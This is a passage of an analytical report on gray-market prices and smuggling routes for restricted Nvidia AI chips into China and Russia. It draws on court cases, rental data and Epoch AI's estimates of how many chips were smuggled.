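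The November price is much harder to justify. B300s outside China rented for $7.19 per GPU-hour on November 24, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). An eight-GPU server rented out every hour of the year would earn about $504,000 (8 × 8,760 × $7.19). At that rate, an American owner could recover $550,000 in about 13 months, but a Chinese owner charging the same rent would need about six years to recover $3 million.

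An FT survey in June found that rents in China matched or exceeded American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. But they would have to be about twice the American level to repay $3 million in three years, and nobody seems to have reported rents that high.

A few buyers might still pay $3 million. A company that needs one server this month and cannot send its data abroad might value it far above the market rent, and others may hope to resell at a higher price. But many of the $3 million quotes may never have led to a sale, and the price per server was probably lower for large orders. The price for delivery in several weeks is a better guide to what a company planning a data center would have paid.

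### Why did A100s cost so much less?

Chip traders told the FT that the price of an A100 server had risen from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 yuan in June 2026. Tom's Hardware converts the higher figure to $82,000 in one place and $67,000 in another. At the exchange rate Reuters used in April, 600,000 yuan is $88,000.

If the server holds eight A100s, each costs about $11,000, including its share of the server. That is not far above Compute Exchange's $7,000 to $9,500 for a used 80 GB A100. However, the reported price doesn't specify the number of chips or their memory, and the result depends heavily on both:

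| A100s in the server | Price per A100, late 2025 | Price per A100, June 2026 | June price divided by US price of a used 80 GB A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | $3,700 | $11,000 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Four | $7,300 | $22,000 | 2.3–3.1 |
| One | $29,000 | $88,000 | 9–13 |

Training servers usually hold eight chips, but some Chinese institutions have bought four at a time, including Beihang University and the state institute in C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). If the A100 servers held four chips each, the A100 premium would have been about 1 in late 2025 and between 2 and 3 in June, almost the same as for the B300.

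One odd source suggests an even higher price per chip. *实验物理垃圾佬的高性能 GPU 集群* (武, 2025), a set of student slides from December 2025, quotes a teacher's letter complaining that financial trading firms had driven used A100s up to 200,000 yuan each in early November. If the teacher meant November 2025, one chip cost as much as the FT's whole server. But the slides do not date the letter, and it may well be older. The United States tightened its controls in October 2023, so the letter could refer to that November.

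The tripling may also be exaggerated, because it compares a typical price in late 2025 with the highest price in June, and because the two servers may have differed.

If the servers did hold eight chips, the obvious explanation for the low premium is the stock of A100s already in China. A dealer who resells one of those doesn't have to bring it across a border, so there is no risk of a customs seizure. The price then depends on what Chinese owners will accept and Chinese buyers will pay, and could even fall below the American price.

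This would also explain why A100 prices rose so quickly once demand grew. Nobody can add to the stock of legally imported A100s, and their owners had less reason to sell when replacements were scarce.

Smuggling should eventually limit the price, because at some level importing used A100s becomes profitable. That level can be high, since a server with old chips is about as heavy and conspicuous as one with new chips. If moving it costs $100,000, a dealer who pays $50,000 for an eight-A100 server abroad must charge at least $150,000 to break even, even with no seizures. At a price of $88,000, dealers would probably smuggle B300s instead and leave A100s to the domestic trade, although loose cards are cheaper to move than whole servers.

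A100s are also worth less to a buyer who wants B300s because they are slower and have less than a third of the memory, so their price cannot rise in step with the B300's indefinitely. The price of H100s in China would help distinguish between these explanations, because H100s are also old but China has no large stock of legal ones. There seems to be no published price for an H100 in China in 2026.

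### What happened after the remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy B300s could legally rent them in a country such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against this on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. A data center anywhere in the world now needs a US license to serve companies headquartered in China, and the size threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*).

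The rule works as a rough test of how separate the Chinese market is from the rest of the world. It removed Chinese customers from the market outside China without changing the number of B300s that existed. If chips could move freely into China, their owners would send them there and the price gap would shrink; otherwise, prices should fall outside China and rise inside it.

The second outcome fits what happened in the following weeks. Sellers offered thousands of B300s, and one told the marketplace GPU Mart that it was selling because of the rule, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). The average B300 rent outside China fell about 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. In the same article, the chief executive of Liquid Compute, the data provider that publishes these rents, described Asian data centers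 as "trying to broker it into the US".

In China, B300 rents rose by almost 10 percent from mid-November to early December, according to 方. Together, the two changes widened the rent gap by about 18 percent (1.10 / 0.93 = 1.18).

At the prices above, 100 B300 servers were worth $55 million to an American buyer and, at least on paper, $300 million in Shenzhen. Yet many owners in the sell-off looked for buyers elsewhere, which suggests that the border and the legal risk deter large companies, even if some middlemen ignore both. But the staff of a marketplace such as GPU Mart would not hear about servers that owners quietly sold to smugglers.

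One weakness of the test is that most of the increase in Chinese server prices happened before the rule. A B300 server already cost $2.8 million on November 9, a week before the announcement, so more than 90 percent of the rise from $590,000 to $3 million had already taken place. The rule may have added to a premium that already existed.

Before November 16, Nvidia had already said it would not sell to cloud companies that rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) says that after the rule, some sellers refused to supply any neocloud with Chinese customers. The fall in rents since October could therefore reflect Nvidia's policy as well as the government's.

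Other rental data are mixed. In the last week of November, when B300 rents fell, EconoTimes reported that B200 rents rose 4.7 percent, to $9.52 an hour. Its B300 price of $10.85 is also far above Liquid Compute's. A surge in supply from Asian data centers should have lowered B200 rents too, unless those data centers had bought mostly B300s. Some American AI companies were also trying to rent out servers they did not need, which would have lowered rents even without a new rule.

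The rule may also have affected smuggling, because it tightened licensing for shipments to Southeast Asia, and Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to four countries there. Chinese prices could have risen because customers lost access to rented chips, because fewer servers were available to smuggle, or for both reasons.

### Enforcement, demand and China's import limits

People in the trade mostly blame American enforcement for the price gap. Four sources told Reuters that the B300 became scarce after US prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder in March 2026. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*, traders told the FT that Taiwan and Malaysia had also tightened their controls, and one said dealing in the chips was becoming riskier.

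The timing partly supports the view that enforcement raised prices. In July 2025, smuggled B200s were widely available in China, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. The premium was still low at the end of that year, then rose as the investigations multiplied. But Reuters' sources said that prices had been climbing since early 2026, before the March charges. The largest jump, from 8 million yuan to over 15 million, came between June and September. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people with illegal server exports in late August, but that seems too small an event to double the price by itself. Traders may also prefer to blame the authorities for high prices because they profit from them.

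A high price does not prove that fewer chips are reaching China, either. If Chinese demand grew fast enough, smugglers could bring in more B300s than before and still charge more for each.

Demand in China grew quickly. The AI developers MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen reported up to seven times as much token usage in February and March 2026 as in December, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited by Pan and colleagues. But demand was rising in other countries too. B200 rents increased 111 percent between January and October, according to figures from the investment firm a16z in 快科技's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026).

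If that 2.11-fold increase fairly measures worldwide demand, it would explain roughly a doubling in the value of a B300 server. Over about the same period, the price in China rose from 4 million to 17 million yuan, a factor of 4.25. Dividing 4.25 by 2.11 leaves a further factor of about two, which must have come from something specific to China. This estimate is rough because a server's value can rise by more than its rent.

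The premium also compares prices for different delivery times. The US price of a B300 server rose by only 10 percent between late 2025 and April 2026, but the $550,000 price is for customers who wait for their order, while the Shenzhen price is for immediate delivery. If an American buyer who could not wait had to pay the 58 percent markup that Silicon Data found for the B200, a B300 server would cost about $870,000, and the late November premium would be about 3.5 instead of 5.5.

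China's own import limits probably account for some of the rest of the gap. Reuters' sources said uncertainty over the H200 had pushed up the price of the B300. An H200 is slower, but a company that could import it freely would have less reason to pay several times the American price for a smuggled B300. With the 25 percent US tariff and China's 13 percent value-added tax, a legally imported H200 server would cost about 1.4 times its American price, before any dealer's profit.

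The possible supply is large compared with the gray market. If a tenth of the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong entered the mainland, they would fill 7,500 eight-GPU servers. By comparison, the middleman Zhou Zijie went to Shenzhen in August because of a rumor that there were 1,000 B300 servers in the whole city. Prices kept rising after Tencent and ByteDance received H200s that month, but those chips had to stay in Hong Kong.

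Beijing could therefore reduce the premium considerably without any change in American policy. If it released the H200s and prices for B300s in Shenzhen then fell sharply, that would be good evidence that its import limits had been keeping them high. If prices barely moved, the more likely causes would be demand for the newest chips and the difficulty of smuggling them.

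## How do chips reach controlled destinations after the first sale?

A controlled destination is a country or end user to which US rules forbid shipping a given chip without a license. China is the main one for AI chips, and Russia is another. In the largest US prosecutions, middlemen allegedly bought new servers in the name of a company in Southeast Asia, then sent them on to China. Chips can also reach China after a data center abroad installs them, or after a dealer buys them used and exports them. There is much less public evidence for these two routes, and it does not show that used chips have been a major source so far.

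### Three different routes

News reports tend to describe all of this as smuggling, but the routes involve different sellers and leave different records.

| Route | Who holds the goods, in order | Paperwork | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New servers bought for a false end user | Server maker or reseller, front company, freight company, buyer in China | Purchase order, signed statement about the end user, shipping documents; some of these are false | Strong: several prosecutions and two guilty pleas |
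| Equipment installed abroad and later moved | Server maker, data-center operator, reseller or freight company, buyer in China | Accurate records of the first sale, sometimes an export license; later, private contracts and shipping documents | Suggestive: a server rack in Shanghai that its maker traced to a customer in Malaysia |
| Used chips bought on the open market | First owner, dealer, exporter, buyer in China | Accurate records of the first sale, a private invoice for the resale, an export declaration that may be false | Weak: one prosecution over 400 A100s that may have been used |

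When the end user is false, the maker records a completed first sale to a company that never uses the hardware. The server may pass through three or four companies and still be new when it reaches China. A vendor in Shenzhen who offers a sealed server therefore probably got it through the first route.

### New servers bought for a false end user

The largest case concerns Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the allegations and refers to Supermicro only as a US manufacturer.

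According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user. The manufacturer often assembled them in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China, although nobody involved had a license to do so.

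The $2.5 billion is the amount the Southeast Asian company spent, though several news reports treat it as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors give a figure for servers sent to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege that at least $510 million worth went there. The rest of the company's purchases may have gone there too.

The defendants also allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas to make it seem that the missing servers were in storage. They showed some of these to the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025 and later reused them for a Commerce Department inspection. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers, probably this one.

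Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after Supermicro received a grand jury subpoena (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

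Sun's plea is strong evidence that servers were diverted, but it does not prove what Liaw or Chang did. The servers were new, since they came straight from the manufacturer. The indictment lists the B200, H100 and H200 as restricted chips.

In a second case from March 2026, prosecutors in Georgia accused Stanley Yi Zheng, of Hong Kong, and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, of trying to buy servers for China in the names of companies in Thailand. The servers were never delivered. In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Of these, 600 contained a chip that could not be exported to China without a license. English signed a statement that the servers were not going to China, and later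 paid more than $20 million toward the order.

The order began to fail in January 2024, when English asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and that nobody from the supposed Thai buyer was copied on the emails. The chip's manufacturer then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. In April, English allegedly tried to order another 500 servers for a different Thai company, and that deal failed too.

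The group sought A100s, H100s and A800s (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia presented the case as proof that its checks work, because the group received no GPUs from the company. That is fair for these orders, but the Supermicro case suggests that a better-prepared buyer could pass such checks for more than a year. Gerut reported in May 2026 that prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges.

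On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a server reseller near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses Lui of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to get servers to China. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government.

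According to the indictment described in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), EarthMade bought restricted servers between 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with documents that named acceptable buyers. It received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024. Shipping companies normally charge to move goods rather than buy them, so this money probably came from someone else.

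According to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a paper on verifying where chips are, the servers contained A100s, H100s, and RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 gaming cards. The RTX 5090 only went on sale in January 2025, so either the alleged scheme lasted longer than Kovar's dates suggest or the list includes a chip that was not in these shipments.

It is not clear from public accounts of the case whether the servers were new. Lui allegedly ordered 27 of them in one transaction for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. If each held eight GPUs, that is about $35,000 per GPU, a normal price for a new H100 and far too much for a used A100. But H100s were scarce in early 2024 and some used ones were expensive, so the price alone does not rule out used servers. Lui faces charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money.

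### Exporters who bought chips in the United States

In three smaller cases, companies in the United States allegedly obtained chips and exported them with misleading documents. These cases are closer to the used trade because some of the chips came from intermediaries instead of directly from a server maker.

In August 2025, federal agents in California arrested two Chinese nationals, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* alleges that their company, ALX Solutions, exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China between October 2022 and July 2025. Records showed at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX received no payments from those companies, but it did receive payments from businesses in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one business in January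 2024.

The complaint describes one of the chips as the "most powerful GPU chip on the market", probably the H100. It is not clear whether the goods were new or used. Neither defendant entered a plea at the first hearing, and the court scheduled their arraignment for September 2025.

In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million from China. The court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for February 2026.

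Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in the same investigation. Gong's associates allegedly bought Nvidia chips through people who claimed to represent customers in the United States or other permitted countries. Workers at American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with labels from a fake company, and the export documents described the chips as ordinary computer parts. Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the goods for a logistics company in Hong Kong. Both men were in custody when the Justice Department announced the charges in December 2025.

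The third case is the most likely to involve used chips. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged Hon Ning Ho, Brian Curtis Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen with exporting GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), they bought the chips through a Tampa company that called itself a real-estate business but had never handled any property. Raymond, who owned an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied some of the chips.

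The group allegedly sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other of 50 H200s. Prosecutors have not said whether the A100s were second-hand, but the model was more than four years old by then.

The payments also suggest that the A100s may have been used. The defendants allegedly received just over $3.89 million from China for the whole scheme. Even if all of that paid for the A100s, it would be only about $9,700 per chip, slightly less than the usual price of a new one. If some of it paid for the H100s and H200s, the A100s would have been cheaper still. However, investigators may have missed other payments, or a dealer could have been clearing unsold new stock.

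### Equipment installed abroad and later moved

A company in Malaysia can buy servers honestly, install them and later sell them to someone who takes them to China. The original order and any license would be accurate, and the first buyer might not know where the equipment ended up. This differs from the Supermicro case, in which the declared buyer allegedly never intended to use the servers.

The best public evidence for this route is a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Shanghai. Chinese financing records list the rack as security for a $14 million loan, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). A separate record lists another Blackwell server at the same site and names Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte traced the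 72 chips to a customer in Malaysia.

Nobody has shown that the Malaysian customer ever switched the rack on. If the rack went from a warehouse to Shanghai, this would be another case of a new server with a false end user, or of a real customer that changed its mind. Gigabyte's records can show who first bought the rack, but not what happened to it afterward.

The loan was more than four times the normal price of such a rack, which sold for about $3 million earlier in 2026. The lender may have valued the rack at what it would fetch in China, and may also have had other security for the loan.

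The Shanghai site is probably the data center described in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). According to the article, a Bloomberg report, two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a data center linked to Huang. She founded Megaspeed, a neocloud that opened in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Huang's link to the data center does not by itself show that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

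Some chips also leave the United States after their first owner has had them for a while. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News investigation which found that US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. Such a lease or sale can be legal. It makes a chip harder to track, but it is not evidence that the chip went on to China.

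Many more chips could take this route, because data centers in Southeast Asia are trying to sell the B300s they bought for Chinese customers. Any that reach China will be used goods at most a year old, rather than retired A100s.

### Are used chips a major route?

None of the six US cases clearly involved used chips. Export controls apply equally to new and used chips, so prosecutors have little reason to mention whether chips were new or used, and the evidence is mostly indirect.

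| Case | Goods | New or used? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro-linked | Servers with restricted Nvidia chips | New | Bought from the manufacturer |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Servers with A100s, H100s or A800s | New, but never delivered | The chip's manufacturer reviewed the order |
| EarthMade | Servers with A100s, H100s and gaming cards | Not stated; at least some probably new | Price of one order |
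| Geng and Yang | GPUs, probably including H100s | Not stated | – |
| Hsu, Gong and Yuan | H100s and H200s | Not stated; H200s almost certainly new | The H200 had just come out |
| Florida | 400 A100s; H100s and H200s that were stopped | A100s possibly used; H200s almost certainly new | Age and low price of the A100s |

The chips that may have been used account for a tiny part of the total value. At $10,000 each, the 400 A100s were worth $4 million. The dollar amounts given in the Supermicro, EarthMade and Hsu cases add up to about $970 million, more than 200 times as much. Some of EarthMade's A100s might also have been used, but this would not change the comparison much unless used A100s made up a large share of its sales.

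Smuggling used chips to China may rarely have been worth the trouble, because H100s in 2024 and A100s in late 2025 probably cost no more there than in the United States. A large Chinese customer would also have had trouble finding hundreds of matching used servers, since most of the H100s that cloud companies bought were still in use.

The other explanation is that the diversion of used chips is harder to detect. In the Zheng case, the seller and the manufacturer both reviewed the order, and their emails became evidence. A small dealer selling eight used A100s may have no compliance staff, and the manufacturer will probably never hear about the sale. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that investigators in the two California cases had to reconstruct the shipments from shipping and payment records months or years later. That is a lot of work for a box of used cards worth $80,000.

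Used-chip smuggling could be as common as new-server smuggling and still produce no cases if it is harder to detect. Suppose 30 groups smuggle new servers and another 30 smuggle used chips. If investigators catch one in five of the new-server groups, they will make about six cases. If they catch one in fifty of the used-chip groups, there is a 55 percent chance (0.98³⁰) that they will make no used-chip cases. If they caught one in five of the used-chip groups too, that chance would be only about 0.1 percent (0.8³⁰).

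The number of prosecutions is weak evidence of how many people smuggle used chips, but better evidence of the total value smuggled. Smuggling $500 million worth of used A100s would mean moving about 50,000 chips, and an operation that large would be hard to hide from dealers and freight companies. Many small shipments could still add up, especially shipments of loose cards, which are easier to carry than servers.

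The cases also provide little evidence about 2026. David Rybicki, an export-control lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, said that most investigations take years. The reported price of A100 servers in China tripled in the first half of 2026, which may have made used chips worth smuggling for the first time in years. Any prosecutions over that trade would probably not appear until 2028 or later.

Evidence from inside China also does not show whether chips were new or used when they entered the country. The H100s in Shenzhen's repair shops are used now, but most could have been new when they arrived. The same is true of the H100s that Tsinghua University bought.

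### Why Southeast Asia and Hong Kong appear so often

Malaysia appears in the EarthMade, Geng and Yang, and Florida cases, as well as in Gigabyte's account of the Shanghai rack. Singapore and Thailand each appear in two. Southeast Asia has many real data centers, so a large order from a company there does not look suspicious in itself. Until November 2026, most shipments to these countries also needed no US license if the end user was not Chinese.

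Hong Kong has a different role, since shipping restricted chips there already required a license. In the prosecutions, Hong Kong companies mostly appear as funders or transport organizers. Sellers also store chips in the city. According to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, dozens of Chinese vendors on AliExpress list H100s, H200s and Blackwell chips, typically with the goods in warehouses in Hong Kong or abroad. WireScreen notes that dealers may legally sell such chips to countries without an export ban. The listings do not show whether the vendors have the chips or where they have sold them.

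Payment records are often more informative than shipping documents. Geng and Yang's company shipped goods to one set of companies and received payment from another, and much of the funding in the Hsu and Florida cases came directly from China. A bank or investigator who saw both the payments and the shipments would have had reason to ask questions, but usually no single organization sees both.

The license requirement that took effect in November should make false end users easier to detect, because officials can check the buyer before the goods leave. But a license does not control what happens later. Gigabyte says the racks it sent to Malaysia had an export license, yet one of them still seems to have ended up in Shanghai.

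Smugglers could also shift their routes to other countries. Rybicki mentioned Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and the Maldives as transit points for controlled technology bound for Russia or China. But Gerut's article covers many kinds of chips and does not show that AI chips have taken those routes in large numbers.

### Offers to buyers in Russia

*A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, December 2026) described a Chinese company that was offering the servers to customers in Russia. WireScreen, which did the original research, identified the company as Foshan Runli Technology, or Runli Tech, based near Guangzhou. Runli Tech has advertised on a Russian-language Telegram channel since 2023 and has posted dozens of offers of restricted chips since November 2025.

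On October 12, 2026, Runli Tech advertised 80 B300 servers that it said were in Malaysia. It planned to ship them to Hong Kong and then to Russia or another country. US rules restrict B300 exports to Russia and China, so the stop in Hong Kong would need a license as well. The company declined WireScreen's request for comment.

The offer is large enough to raise doubts. The 80 servers would contain 640 chips and cost about $44 million at American prices. In Shenzhen, where sellers were asking about $2.5 million per server that week, they would have been worth $200 million. A company in the same province would have had little reason to look for customers in Russia unless Russians were paying at least as much. Runli Tech may have been advertising servers that belonged to someone else, as many middlemen in Shenzhen do.

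Runli Tech has also made smaller offers. In September it advertised one B300 server in Malaysia, and in October it advertised two Lenovo servers with eight H200s each, along with delivery to Russia and customs paperwork. The B300s were probably new, but the H200s could have been new or used. The company has also described equipment as available in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, which suggests that some restricted chips enter China and then leave.

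Trade records show that Runli Tech sent semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within the past three years. This makes its offers more believable, but a customs entry for a server does not prove that the server contained a restricted GPU. A second source for this trade, the Huaqiangbei vendor who said he had Russian and Iranian customers, was also describing his own business.

The flow of chips to Russia is better documented but consists mainly of much simpler parts. A Ukrainian government analysis that Gerut cites found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 percent of them American, but the chips in missiles are typically cheap, common parts such as microcontrollers. WireScreen notes that Russia is not developing leading AI models and uses advanced chips mainly to support its defense industry. Russia's demand for AI servers is therefore probably far smaller than China's,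 although even a few dozen servers could be useful to a military laboratory.

After the new US rule came out in November, Runli Tech warned its Russian customers that having GPUs in Malaysia or Hong Kong no longer guaranteed that it could legally reexport them. Sending B300s to Russia without a license was already illegal, but the rule may have made the servers harder to obtain in Malaysia, or made their owners less willing to sell to a company that advertises on Telegram.

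## How many chips pass through these markets?

No trade body or research group appears to have published a count of how many used A100s and H100s are sold each year, legally or illegally. The only figures for the legal trade are partial, such as the 9,600 A100s that one reseller listed on eBay.

Researchers have put more effort into estimating how many chips smugglers have taken into China, most of which were probably new. The most detailed attempt is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that the chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 had as much computing power as 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

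Epoch AI uses a unit called the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. An A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an H100 about 1,979 trillion, so an A100 counts as 0.32 H100e. A B200 counts as about 2.5.

### Adding up the known cases

Epoch AI combined two separate estimates. The first uses allegations of chip diversion from court documents and news reports in 2024 and 2025. It counts chips that were allegedly sent to China or went missing, and excludes attempts known to have failed. The total is about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and two cases account for about 90 percent of the computing power.

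| Case | Chips | H100e | Share that may have reached China, according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro-linked servers | 80,000 | 141,000 | Half to all |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | None to all |
| Ten smaller cases | About 29,000 | About 28,000 | Varies |

The Supermicro figure covers the full $2.5 billion that the Southeast Asian buyer spent. If Epoch AI had counted only the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors specifically allege went to China, and assumed the same mix of chips, the figure would be about 29,000 H100e. That is probably too low, because the indictment also alleges that most of the servers went to China.

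The Megaspeed figure of about 50,000 GPUs is the difference between what the company imported and what Nvidia found. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, and Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining GPUs could be in China, in a warehouse or with a lawful buyer somewhere else, and later evidence has not settled which. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reported that imports continued after Nvidia says it cut the company off.

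Epoch AI then makes two adjustments. It assumes that about 80 percent of what the allegations describe is accurate, with a range of 61 to 94 percent. It also assumes that investigators and journalists have found only about a quarter of all diversion. In simplified form:

smuggled chips = alleged chips that reached China × accuracy / detection rate

Taking the middle of the range for the two big cases and all of the smaller ones gives about 190,000 H100e that reached China. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 152,000, and dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats such a calculation many times with random values for each uncertain input, gave a median of about 530,000.

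This method's estimate depends far more on the detection rate than on any other input. Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for that rate (a footnote gives 10 to 60). With other inputs fixed, a rate of 80 percent gives 190,000 H100e and a rate of 10 percent gives 1.5 million, which is almost the simulation's full range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. By comparison, removing Megaspeed would lower the middle estimate from 610,000 to about 430,000.

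There is no direct evidence for the detection rate. Epoch AI based it partly on the detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which it puts at 25 and 33 percent. It argues that smuggled chips should be easier to detect than many other illicit goods because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable for a company with invoices and bank records, but less convincing for a dealer who sends a few used cards abroad at a time.

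### Counting the vendors

The second estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China selling restricted chips by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI took this method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were advertising restricted chips online. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own searches. They assumed the true number could be half or double that, which gave a range of 38 to 150 vendors. Epoch AI used the same range for 2024. For 2025 it used a wider range, 20 to 200, because fewer reports that year included a count.

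Both studies put sales per vendor at 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or about 200 to 12,000 a year. Epoch AI raised the upper limit to 40,000 a year for April to July 2025, when the US government had stopped sales of the H20 and one distributor, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold nearly $400 million of servers. Digitimes put the price of a server with eight B200s at $420,000 to $490,000, so $400 million would buy 6,500 to 7,600 chips. Over three months, that is an annual rate of 26,000 to 30,000.

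Some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling and never deal with a vendor. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of the chips pass through vendors, with a range of 57 to 96 percent, and scales up the total accordingly:

chips per year = vendors × chips per vendor / share sold through vendors

In round numbers for 2024, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. If those sales were 80 percent of all smuggled chips, smugglers brought in 150,000. The next table shows how this estimate changes when one input is varied at a time.

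| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vendors | 40 | 80,000 | 150 | 300,000 |
| Chips per vendor per year | 200 | 19,000 | 12,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Share sold through vendors | 95% | 126,000 | 60% | 200,000 |

The number of chips each vendor sells affects the result most by far. Varying it makes the high result 60 times the low one, compared with about four times for the number of vendors. This input also has the weakest evidence. Grunewald and Fist calculated from news reports that vendors sold about 200 chips a year on average, but the reports also describe single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800. The 1,600 in the example is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, not an observed figure.

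The table exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, because it raises or lowers the sales of all 75 vendors together. Treating each vendor's sales as independent would make the total look far more certain than it is, because high and low sellers would mostly cancel out. Epoch AI chose a compromise in which vendors differ from each other but also share good and bad years.

### Combining the two estimates

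The vendor method gives a median of about 700,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI repeatedly draws one value from each method and averages them, giving the diversion method more weight because court documents contain specific quantities.

The result, 660,000, is closer to the vendor estimate because both distributions have a long upper tail. If each method were equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.6 million, the median of each would be 500,000. But the median of the averages of the nine equally likely pairs would be 900,000, because a single high value is enough to pull an average up.

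Averaging also narrows the range, perhaps too much. The bottom of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than the bottom of either method's range. That would make sense if the two methods' errors were unrelated, but the methods share some evidence. Five of the smaller diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's list of resale evidence, and both methods depend on a few investigations by the same newspapers. If those reporters were misled, both estimates would be too high.

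The true total is probably above 300,000 H100e, since journalists and prosecutors are unlikely to have found most of the trade. Epoch AI considers this almost certain, which is too strong given that the lower end of its own diversion estimate is 180,000 and the Megaspeed chips remain unaccounted for.

### From hundreds of chips to hundreds of thousands

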